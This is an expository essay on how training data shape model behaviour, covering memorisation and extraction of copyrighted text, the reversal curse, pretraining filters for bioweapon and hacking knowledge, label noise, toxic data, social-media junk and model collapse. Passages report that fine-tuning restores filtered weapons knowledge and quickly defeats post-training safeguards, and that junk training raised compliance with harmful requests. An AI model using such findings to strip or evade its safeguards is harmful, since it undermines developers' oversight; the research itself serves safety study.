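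Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to inferring what a model contains from what it outputs. Lemley and Cooper summarise this objection with an analogy to brain scans. Software can turn a scan into a recognisable picture of what someone was looking at, but the scan is not that picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system reconstructs the picture from the scan, whereas the language model generates the text itself. Comparing matched passages that the model did and did not see in training gives a stronger answer, because only the seen passages come out and the prompts cannot explain the difference.

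### The argument that a copy must be easy to extract

Lemley and Cooper agree that memorised text is in the weights, but they expect American courts to find a copy only when the text is straightforward to extract. They think a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the Harry Potter book, because a short prompt produces nearly the whole text every time. They reach the opposite conclusion about Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Meta trained the model on that book too, but when given its opening, the model continued with a different story.

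The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a prompt produces the original passage once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the model, since it can produce more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the model generates those 999 as it goes along, it may generate the matching one in the same way. On this view, the model contains what it needs to generate the work, but not a copy that is "fixed" for more than a short time, as the American statute requires.

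They recognise a difficulty with this argument. The memorised passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. In another 1,000 attempts, the memorised passage would probably turn up again, but the other outputs would almost all be new. Something in the weights therefore makes that passage much more likely than the other outputs, even if a court decides not to call it a copy.

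### A passage that appears once in a billion attempts

The two positions differ on a more extreme case, in which a model given the preceding text has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the next 50 tokens of a novel exactly. That is an average probability of 0.66 per token.

Cooper and Grimmelmann require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence. How high that is depends on how predictable the text is. Lemley and Cooper report probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ for text from books that a model could not have seen. The passage, at one in a billion, is at least ten million times as probable, so the model has very likely memorised something about it. One in a billion would not be enough for an encyclopedia entry, because in the Wikipedia test described earlier, a 50-token passage needed a probability of about one in 110,000 to count as memorised.

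Even in the novel, the weights hold only part of the passage. Picking out a continuation with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes

log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30 bits

of information from outside the model, compared with 53 bits for an unseen passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Training has thus supplied about 23 bits, and whoever extracts the passage must find the other 30. They could make three billion attempts, which would give them a 95 per cent chance of success and take about 35 days at a thousand attempts a second. They would then still have to recognise the right output, most easily by comparing it with the novel. For the toothpick, the user supplies everything. For the Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, the user supplies almost nothing.

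Cooper and Grimmelmann's analogy fits this case badly. They imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time, and say it would be absurd to deny that the jukebox contains the recording. But the record inside the jukebox is complete, and only the player is unreliable. The model has a low probability of reproducing the passage because its weights lack some of the information needed to choose the right words. Ruling out coincidence shows that the model has memorised something about the passage, but not that it contains the whole passage.

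Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a model does not contain a copy of a passage if the only way to obtain it is to sample a billion times. But software can also use beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it finds. Beam search involves no chance, so it gives the same result every time. Lemley and Cooper note that it can often return a passage with a probability of only 0.1 per cent, because every other continuation may be even less probable.

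The same could happen with a passage whose probability is one in a billion. If no other 50-token continuation is as probable, beam search may find the passage on the first attempt, making extraction easy. If another continuation has a probability of one in 100 million, beam search will probably return that one instead. Even on Lemley and Cooper's test, the passage's probability alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model contains a copy, because extraction also depends on the competing continuations and the software available to search them.

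Lemley and Cooper's test is probably the better guide to what courts will do. The Munich ruling relied on lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple requests, which are very different from a billion attempts at extraction. But the test has the awkward consequence that a model containing no copy of a novel at release could later count as containing one, even with the same weights, if researchers find better extraction methods, as Lemley and Cooper expect.

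## Having seen something and being able to produce it

Copyright disputes concern particular works, but people more often look at a training corpus to judge what a model can do. Experiments show that models fail at some things their corpus contains and succeed at some things it lacks. This supports only a weaker version of the resemblance view, which holds that ability follows frequency and that a model loses an ability if developers remove the subject from its corpus. Removing a subject works well only if the model cannot learn the same ability from the remaining text.

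### Concepts that image generators leave out

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for things that appear in the training data but are missing or wrong in generated pictures. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all trained at least partly on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They had each model generate a picture from each of 10,000 LAION-5B captions, then compared the results with the images that originally came with those captions.

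To avoid choosing the concepts in advance, the team used an image-recognition network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites that list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000 visual concepts. Each picture then has a strength for every concept, which is zero for most of them. The measure for concept k is

δ(k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r − g))

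where r is the concept's average strength in the real images and g its average strength in the generated ones. If the two are equal, δ is 0.5. The team calls a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. A δ of 0.1 does not mean that the concept appears a tenth as often, because a generator could also get a low value by drawing it less clearly.

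All four generators suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, but each distribution had a longer tail on the suppressed side, with skewness ranging from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated concepts included wood-grain backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals.

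Part of the pattern comes from the data, since concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors. But the generators also differed. The δ values of the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but version 1.5's correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The four share much of their training data, so their design and training must also matter. Preference training reduced the errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the model already had some ability that its images had not shown.

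A low δ doesn't prove that a generator can't produce a concept. It may leave out a bird feeder, for example, because the caption didn't mention the one in the photograph. The team also tried a range of prompts written for suppressed concepts, and the generators still mostly failed to produce the whole object, which is better evidence of inability. The results are less reliable for very rare concepts, since 10,000 images contain few examples of them, and the method misses any concept that the recognition network represents poorly.

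### A horse riding an astronaut

Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, it still drew the astronaut riding the horse. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested whether such failures can be explained by how often each combination of subject, verb and object appears in the training data. They analysed about a tenth of the captions in that data and found some 50 million different combinations. They generated pictures for about 769 of them and had five people rate how well each picture matched its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

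More examples clearly helped. Among combinations whose reverse never appeared in the count, the rating rose by 0.31 with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. For combinations with more than 100 examples, 18 of 26 prompts produced a good match.

The evidence is mixed on whether more examples of an astronaut riding a horse make the reverse harder to draw. For prompts with no examples of their own, the number of examples of the reverse made no clear difference. Whether the nouns had their usual roles mattered more. In captions, dogs usually do the chasing and balls hardly ever do, and the prompt "ball chasing a dog" produced two dogs. Where both orders occurred in the data, examples of the rarer order were associated with lower ratings for the more common one, but the effect in the other direction was too weak to be sure of. Lovering and Pavlick found no strong evidence that the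 prompt for a horse riding an astronaut fails because the reverse is common.

They also did not change the training data, so frequency may partly reflect something else, such as how ordinary a scene is. Users of earlier generators noticed a similar bias towards the usual in pictures of clocks, which tended to show ten past ten, the time in most watch advertisements, even when the prompt gave another time. In a later note on their study, Lovering and Pavlick say that reinforcement learning aimed at such failures has apparently helped newer generators, but they expect the underlying weakness to persist in less obvious forms.

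### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models have a comparable weakness, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *The Reversal Curse* using invented celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the facts had to be fictional so that the model could not have learned them in pretraining. One training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the training sentences always put the name first, and for others they always put the description first. After fine-tuning, the team gave the model the second half of a fact and tested whether it could produce the first. When the missing half was a name, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

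The loss function explains why this can happen. The sentence about Barrington trains the model to lower

−log p(description | name)

but the reversed question depends on p(name | description), which the sentence never trains. The two statements are logically equivalent, yet a model that predicts text from left to right has to learn them as separate predictions. The failure concerns recall from the weights. If the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, a capable model can easily say who directed the film.

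Changing the training method can therefore remove much of the problem without adding any new facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text and can use the words on both sides of each gap. On one reversal task, GLM answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly and Llama answered none. Modified fine-tuning then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

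More data alone helps less, because most facts appear rarely on the web, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Their remedy is to train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but with names and similar phrases left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same computing power.

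These experiments used models that are now old, so they don't show how often current systems fail. Ordinary next-token training still doesn't directly teach a model the reverse of a sentence. But famous facts usually appear on the web in both orders, and developers who rewrite much of their corpus with software, as the K2 Team did, can supply the missing order for other facts. The weakness is most likely to remain for obscure facts that appear in a single form.

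### Things that no training item shows

Models must also handle combinations that their corpus lacks, because no corpus could contain them all. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, there are 100 billion combinations of subject, verb and object, 2,000 times as many as Lovering and Pavlick found. An image generator can learn what an astronaut looks like from some pictures and how someone sits on a horse from others. If it represents the two separately, it can draw an astronaut on a horse even if it has never seen a picture of one.

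Lovering and Pavlick's ratings suggest that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can sometimes draw combinations it did not see in training. Where the count found no examples of a combination but did find its reverse, the median rating was 0.25 and the mean 0.44. The upper half of the ratings must therefore have averaged at least 0.63, so the model evidently drew some of these scenes fairly well. A few of the scenes may have been in captions that the count did not cover, so this is only moderate evidence of composition.

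An ability can also come from fragments scattered across unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, although its training documents were in English. Some of those documents contained short French phrases, such as quoted sayings. Someone who classified each document by its main language would have concluded that the corpus contained no French.

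In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that no training document stated. They fine-tuned GPT models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, the models could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in.

Suppose one document gives a distance of 344 kilometres from London, another 878 from Berlin and a third 1,053 from Madrid. On a map, each distance defines a circle. Two of the circles cross at two points, and the third shows which point is right. The model did not need to write out this reasoning when asked. In other experiments, a model trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could describe the function. But the method was unreliable, especially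 with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

Models can work out the identity of a city from scattered distances but cannot reverse a single sentence, because only the first ability lowers the training loss. A model that represents the numbered city as Paris predicts all the distances better, including those it has not yet seen, so every document pushes it towards the same conclusion. Being able to name Daphne Barrington from her film doesn't improve the prediction of any sentence in the training data. A model's inferences from its corpus therefore depend less on what follows logically than on what helps it predict the text.

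### What removing material achieves

Bohacek and colleagues note that researchers found hundreds of illegal images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset in 2023, and that its distributors temporarily withdrew it. Whether a dataset contains such images, who is legally liable for them, and what a model trained on it can produce are separate questions.

When developers remove legal but dangerous text, they usually do so to change what the model can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. In the strict version, the team deleted all flagged documents, 8.42 per cent of those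 for pretraining and 9.36 per cent of those for midtraining. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged midtraining documents, and the team deleted only 4.96 per cent of all midtraining documents.

The test was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original exam, close to the roughly 50 per cent at which the team had stopped training the unfiltered model. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a version in which the model never sees the options together, and calculated the probability of each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had almost no effect on their general knowledge.

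The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the scientific papers the exam questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added to an unfiltered model after pretraining soon stopped working under fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. Those safeguards had hidden the knowledge, much as instruction tuning had hidden the books in Llama 3.1, whereas filtering had kept most of it out of the weights. But 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were trained on, so an attacker with more suitable text could probably restore more of the knowledge.

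Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced what they had removed, so that the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of documents, and trained a model on each. The score on four-option questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chance is 25 per cent, so

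(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33 per cent

of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared. Two-thirds remained, and the team found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. They do not state what share of the corpus they removed, which makes it hard to compare the result with that of O'Brien and colleagues. They also chose a threshold that spared useful text, and a stricter one might have removed more of the knowledge.

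A filter's accuracy on labelled examples was a poor predictor of its effect on the trained model. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary test, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated harmful from harmless text better than the other classifiers. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than it did with no filtering. The team suspects that the artificial documents in the preliminary test, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages.

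Deleting whole documents also misses short passages like the French phrases in GPT-2's corpus. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model could still read the medical words but did not learn to predict them, and in another, a neutral symbol replaced them. The team expressed the effect as a slowdown:

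slowdown = computing power used for the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing tokens caused one of more than 7,000 times. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams, and one told a user that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects.

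The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models, but even the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses. The slowdown also shrank sharply when they deliberately mislabelled a small share of tokens.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

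In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent.

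The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, compared with 57.2 for the version without cuts. It therefore achieved about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking without the material Moonshot had removed.

One explanation is that hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skills. Someone who exploits a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through it, notice a missing check, write a program and debug it. Programmers do the same when they repair software, and manuals on preventing an error usually describe the error too. A task might need five such steps, and the model would have to get every one right.

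| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 96% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% |

These invented figures are close to the scores of K3, the released K3.1 Pro and the version without cuts. They show that better general coding could more than double a hacking score, while losing specialised training lowered the success rate at each step by only two percentage points.

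An isolated fact has no such substitutes. In one exam question, O'Brien and colleagues asked which mutations consistently appeared when researchers studied the airborne spread of a flu virus in mammals. A model cannot work out the answer from general biology because it depends on the results of particular experiments, which only a few documents report. They suggest that filtering works for this kind of knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. They do not expect filtering to work in the same way for tendencies such as rudeness.

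But the Moonshot result has another possible explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was already in the weights, so leaving security material out of the later training could not remove it. By contrast, O'Brien, Chen and Rathi and their colleagues all started from random weights. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to pretrain a model without the security material and then give it the same post-training in general coding.

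The medical experiment also shows that a subject can be broad and still be easy to remove. Doctors combine many skills, but medicine has a large vocabulary and many facts that rarely appear elsewhere, and without them a model has little to apply its general skills to. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would identify text that makes a model better at medicine, which is not always the same text. For hacking, the text that makes a model better could include a large share of all computer code, and removing it would ruin the model's ability to program.

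A model can still use a fact that filtering kept out of its weights if the fact appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper along with a question about it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. An agent that can search the web could find such facts if they are public, though so could the person using it. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this for models that stay on a company's servers. The company could train a model without the dangerous facts and connect it to a database of them only for trusted users.

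## Whether bad data makes a bad model

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out facts that were dangerous because they were accurate. More often, developers filter out text they consider bad because it is wrong, abusive, trivial or machine-made. The resemblance view, like "garbage in, garbage out", predicts that such text makes a model worse roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus. This prediction is more accurate for some kinds of bad text than for others.

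### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a program has to sort pictures of handwritten digits into ten classes, and each picture comes with one correct label. Someone then adds twenty more labels to each picture, drawn at random from all ten classes. On average, each class receives two of them, including the right one:

right class: 1 + 20 ÷ 10 = 3 labels

each wrong class: 20 ÷ 10 = 2 labels

Eighteen of the 21 labels (86 per cent) are now wrong, but they are split evenly among the other classes, so the right class still leads each of them by 3 to 2. A program that always picks the most probable answer therefore makes no mistakes. If all twenty added labels had named the same wrong class, that class would have won by 20 to 1.

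The lead of 3 to 2 is an average. For a single picture, the gap between the right class and any given wrong class has a standard deviation of 2 labels, twice the expected lead, so a wrong class often gets more labels than the right one. Over 1,000 similar pictures, the expected lead is 1,000 labels and the standard deviation is only 63. A network can combine evidence from many pictures because what it learns from one picture of a seven also affects how it classifies other sevens.

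Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, confirmed this on standard image collections. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small network still recognised 91 per cent of handwritten digits in a correctly labelled test set. With ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network correctly classified 85 per cent of photographs of animals and vehicles. Noisier data had to contain more correct labels. To reach 90 per cent on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

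Errors that partly agreed did surprisingly little harm. The team kept twenty noisy labels for each correct one but made some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level with purely random noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below

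(K − 1) ÷ K

where K is the number of classes and the errors fall evenly on all the wrong ones. For ten classes the limit is 90 per cent, the point at which the right class loses its lead.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

If errors cancel out, a model can also do better than any of the people who produced its data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million weights on chess games from the website Lichess. The models were given only the moves and results as text, not the rules. Each model's training data left out players above a certain rating, a measure of skill. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

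They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a program favour the most probable moves. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, in a given position, players choose a good move 40 per cent of the time and each of two blunders 30 per cent of the time. At τ = 1, the model plays like a randomly chosen player and blunders 60 per cent of the time, but at τ = 0.1 it blunders only about 10 per cent of the time.

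Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a perfect imitator at τ = 1 cannot beat the best player, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the model's choice of move is in effect a vote among the players. The vote matters most in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

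The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Players in this larger group chose more similar moves in common positions, and the researchers suspect that this left fewer individual errors for the vote to remove. If most players made the same mistake, it would be the most probable move, and a low temperature would make the model play it more often. The researchers also stress that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that imitation produces ideas beyond an expert's reach.

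### Toxic text

A vote does not remove abuse in the same way, because a base model has no reason to treat insults as mistakes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, nevertheless suspected that some abuse in pretraining would help developers to remove it later. Their reasoning concerns how a network represents concepts. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The team measures the overlap for concept i as

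entanglement = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them or is its exact opposite. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a concept that was rare in the data had high entanglement, which fell as the team added examples. If a model represents abuse in nearly the same direction as some harmless subject, pushing it away from abuse will also damage its handling of that subject.

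To test the idea on language, they pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that its posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the training data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

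As the toxic share rose to 20 per cent, the untreated models wrote more toxic text. But simple classifiers distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly better using the internal activity of the 25 per cent model than using that of the clean model. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, though more parts of the network now separated the two kinds of text particularly well. The team shifted 30 of these parts away from the toxic direction by reversing steering, the method that made text more evil in the persona experiment.

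The team gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two test collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic rater scored the output from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen: clean corpus | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity: clean corpus | Real Toxicity: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
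| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data started out worse than the clean model but ended up better under every treatment. Its most striking score, 2.6, is misleading because strong steering also damaged its general language ability. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by almost half. The clean model's loss rose only from 2.60 to 2.88.

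It is fairer to compare the two models at about the same loss. On Toxigen, the 10 per cent model still does much better, since weak steering brought its score to 16.3 at a loss of only 2.65. On the other test, medium steering gave it a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, about the same as the strongly steered clean model. The preference training results are more persuasive, because they favour the 10 per cent model on both tests and the two models' losses were almost equal, at 2.73 and 2.71.

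With steering, the benefit peaked at 10 per cent. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the scores were nearly the same at 10 and 15 per cent, but worsened to 29.3 and 16.0 at 20 per cent.

Experiments on models of this size can show that a more toxic corpus sometimes produces a less toxic finished model, which contradicts the simple form of the resemblance view, but they cannot establish what share of toxic text would suit a large model. A larger network has more dimensions, so its concepts may already be less crowded. It is also trained on far more text. The 10 per cent model was trained on roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan, and the K2 model's pretraining corpus would contain as many toxic tokens if only one in 7,000 were toxic. A large model may therefore already have enough toxic examples, in which case adding more would only make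 the base model more toxic.

### Junk from social media

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether junk posts from X (formerly Twitter) damage a model. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the supposed effects of trivial online content on people. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, which need not be false or abusive. These had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second definition, GPT-4o-mini classified posts by content, counting clickbait and conspiracy theories, for example, as junk.

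The team trained four finished assistants, Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with half a billion to 7 billion weights. Each was trained on 1.22 million tokens of junk or control posts, using next-token prediction, and then briefly fine-tuned on instructions again. Under the first definition, Llama answered 57.2 per cent of difficult school science questions correctly after training on junk and 72.1 per cent after control posts, when asked to reason step by step. In about three-quarters of its failures after junk, it gave an answer without any reasoning. The Qwen models lost less, between 4 and 7 percentage points.

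The team also gave the models a multiple-choice personality test about what to do in everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before the extra training to 75.7 after junk. It also rose to 39.7 after the control posts, which were long posts that nobody had liked, so about half the increase occurred without junk. The three Qwen models scored only 1.1, 2.1 and 12.2 after junk. Under the second definition of junk, Llama scored 9.3 after a mixture with 80 per cent junk, lower than its 25.8 after control posts alone. The very high score therefore appeared in only one model and under one definition of junk.

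The most serious objection to the study is that further training may damage a finished assistant whatever text it contains. The team's own additional controls for Llama help to test this:

| Text used for further training | Science questions, % correct | Long-document test | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Filtered web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
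| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

In the last column, higher scores are worse. Training on junk lowered the model's score on the science questions by 20 percentage points, but training on filtered web pages lowered it by more than 10, so over half of the loss can occur without any junk. On the long-document test, web pages did little harm, but random posts did about three-quarters as much harm as junk. That harm seems to come mainly from ordinary posts on X, perhaps because they are short.

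When the team selected posts only by popularity, the gap between junk and control on the science questions was 16.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 when they selected only by length, so length does not explain the whole effect. The team does not know what about popular posts causes this. The junk posts under the first definition were angrier and more negative than the controls, but the team did not vary those qualities separately.

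The size of the effect also depends on the size of the training steps. With steps a tenth as large, the gap on the long-document test shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points, but the gap on science questions without step-by-step reasoning, which was smaller to begin with, hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 5 percentage points lower on those questions after training on junk, but that test had no control posts, so the drop could have come from further training in general rather than from the junk.

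The team describes the damage as lasting because, even after fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, Llama remained 17 percentage points below its original score on the science questions with reasoning. That is evidence against a quick repair, but developers do far more training than this after pretraining. The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining, in which junk is mixed with everything else, so it is most relevant to a company that updates a finished model with a stream of recent posts.

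### Models trained on the output of models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on text generated by the previous one. According to the summary of this finding in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanish and the models' behaviour narrows.

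Rare things disappear when models are trained on other models' output, because a sample can miss them. Suppose one soup recipe in a corpus of 1,000 uses sorrel, and a model learns that proportion perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new recipes, the chance that none of them uses sorrel is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A second model trained only on those recipes would then have no examples of sorrel to learn from. If each later model is also trained only on 1,000 recipes from the one before, the chance that sorrel has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 per cent. Onions, which are in most of the recipes, have almost no chance of disappearing. Real models also make mistakes, which the next generation learns too.

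This example assumes that someone throws away the old recipes in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding the old data with keeping it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on short children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Replacing the old stories with a larger and larger collection of new ones only slowed the rise, so a larger corpus alone did not prevent collapse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the benefit of keeping the original data did not depend on a person having written it.

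For simple linear models, they can calculate the error exactly. If E is the error of the first model, the error of the nth is

with replacement: E × n

with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.645 × E

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E with replacement and 1.55 times E with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because generation i supplies only 1/i of the corpus. Its random errors therefore shift the model by 1/i as much and add 1/i² as much to the squared error. Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with pictures of faces, where the error still rose, though slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

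*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) replies that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that it can be worse in larger models. According to *Context Collapse*, a synthetic share of 0.1 per cent can be enough to stop a model improving. These findings seem to contradict the result for accumulation because the two sides define collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that, under accumulation, the error remains bounded even though the share of real data also falls towards zero, so in that sense there is no collapse. Accumulation prevents a steady decline, but a much larger corpus may still bring no improvement. If every generation had added fresh real data instead, the linear model's error after ten generations would have been about a tenth of E or less, rather than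 1.55 times E.

Work from 2026 has done little to change this division. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result for data that follow a bell curve, but adds that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the result. Developers have little reason to discard their human text, and they don't use synthetic text as these experiments do. They can have software rewrite existing documents, as the K2 Team did, and discard answers that fail a check. Such checks add information that a model's unfiltered output lacks.

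### What determines the damage

Text written by a model is more likely to repeat the same errors, and this repetition matters more than the number of errors. If one model writes a thousand recipes, most of them may contain the same mistake. Sampling at a low temperature, which helped the chess models, makes this worse when the most probable answer is wrong.

The share of bad data is also less informative than the amount of good data that remains. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones. Li and colleagues likewise kept the amount of clean text constant, and accumulation works because the original data stay in the corpus. Even in the social media study, when junk was defined by content, replacing a fifth of it with better posts restored Llama's score on the science questions. A corpus that is 10 per cent bad can therefore produce very different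 models, depending on whether the bad text was added to the good text or replaced some of it.

The stage at which bad data enter training gives some support to the swamping view. Llama 3 had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 12 million times as many as the junk posts contained. The same posts would probably have had no measurable effect if they had been scattered through pretraining, but they came last and undiluted, after the training that had made the model a useful assistant. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can have even wider effects. The 4chan posts, by contrast, came first, so later training could make use of what the model had learned from them. Early data can still affect the finished model, however, as *Alignment Pretraining* reported for writing about AI.

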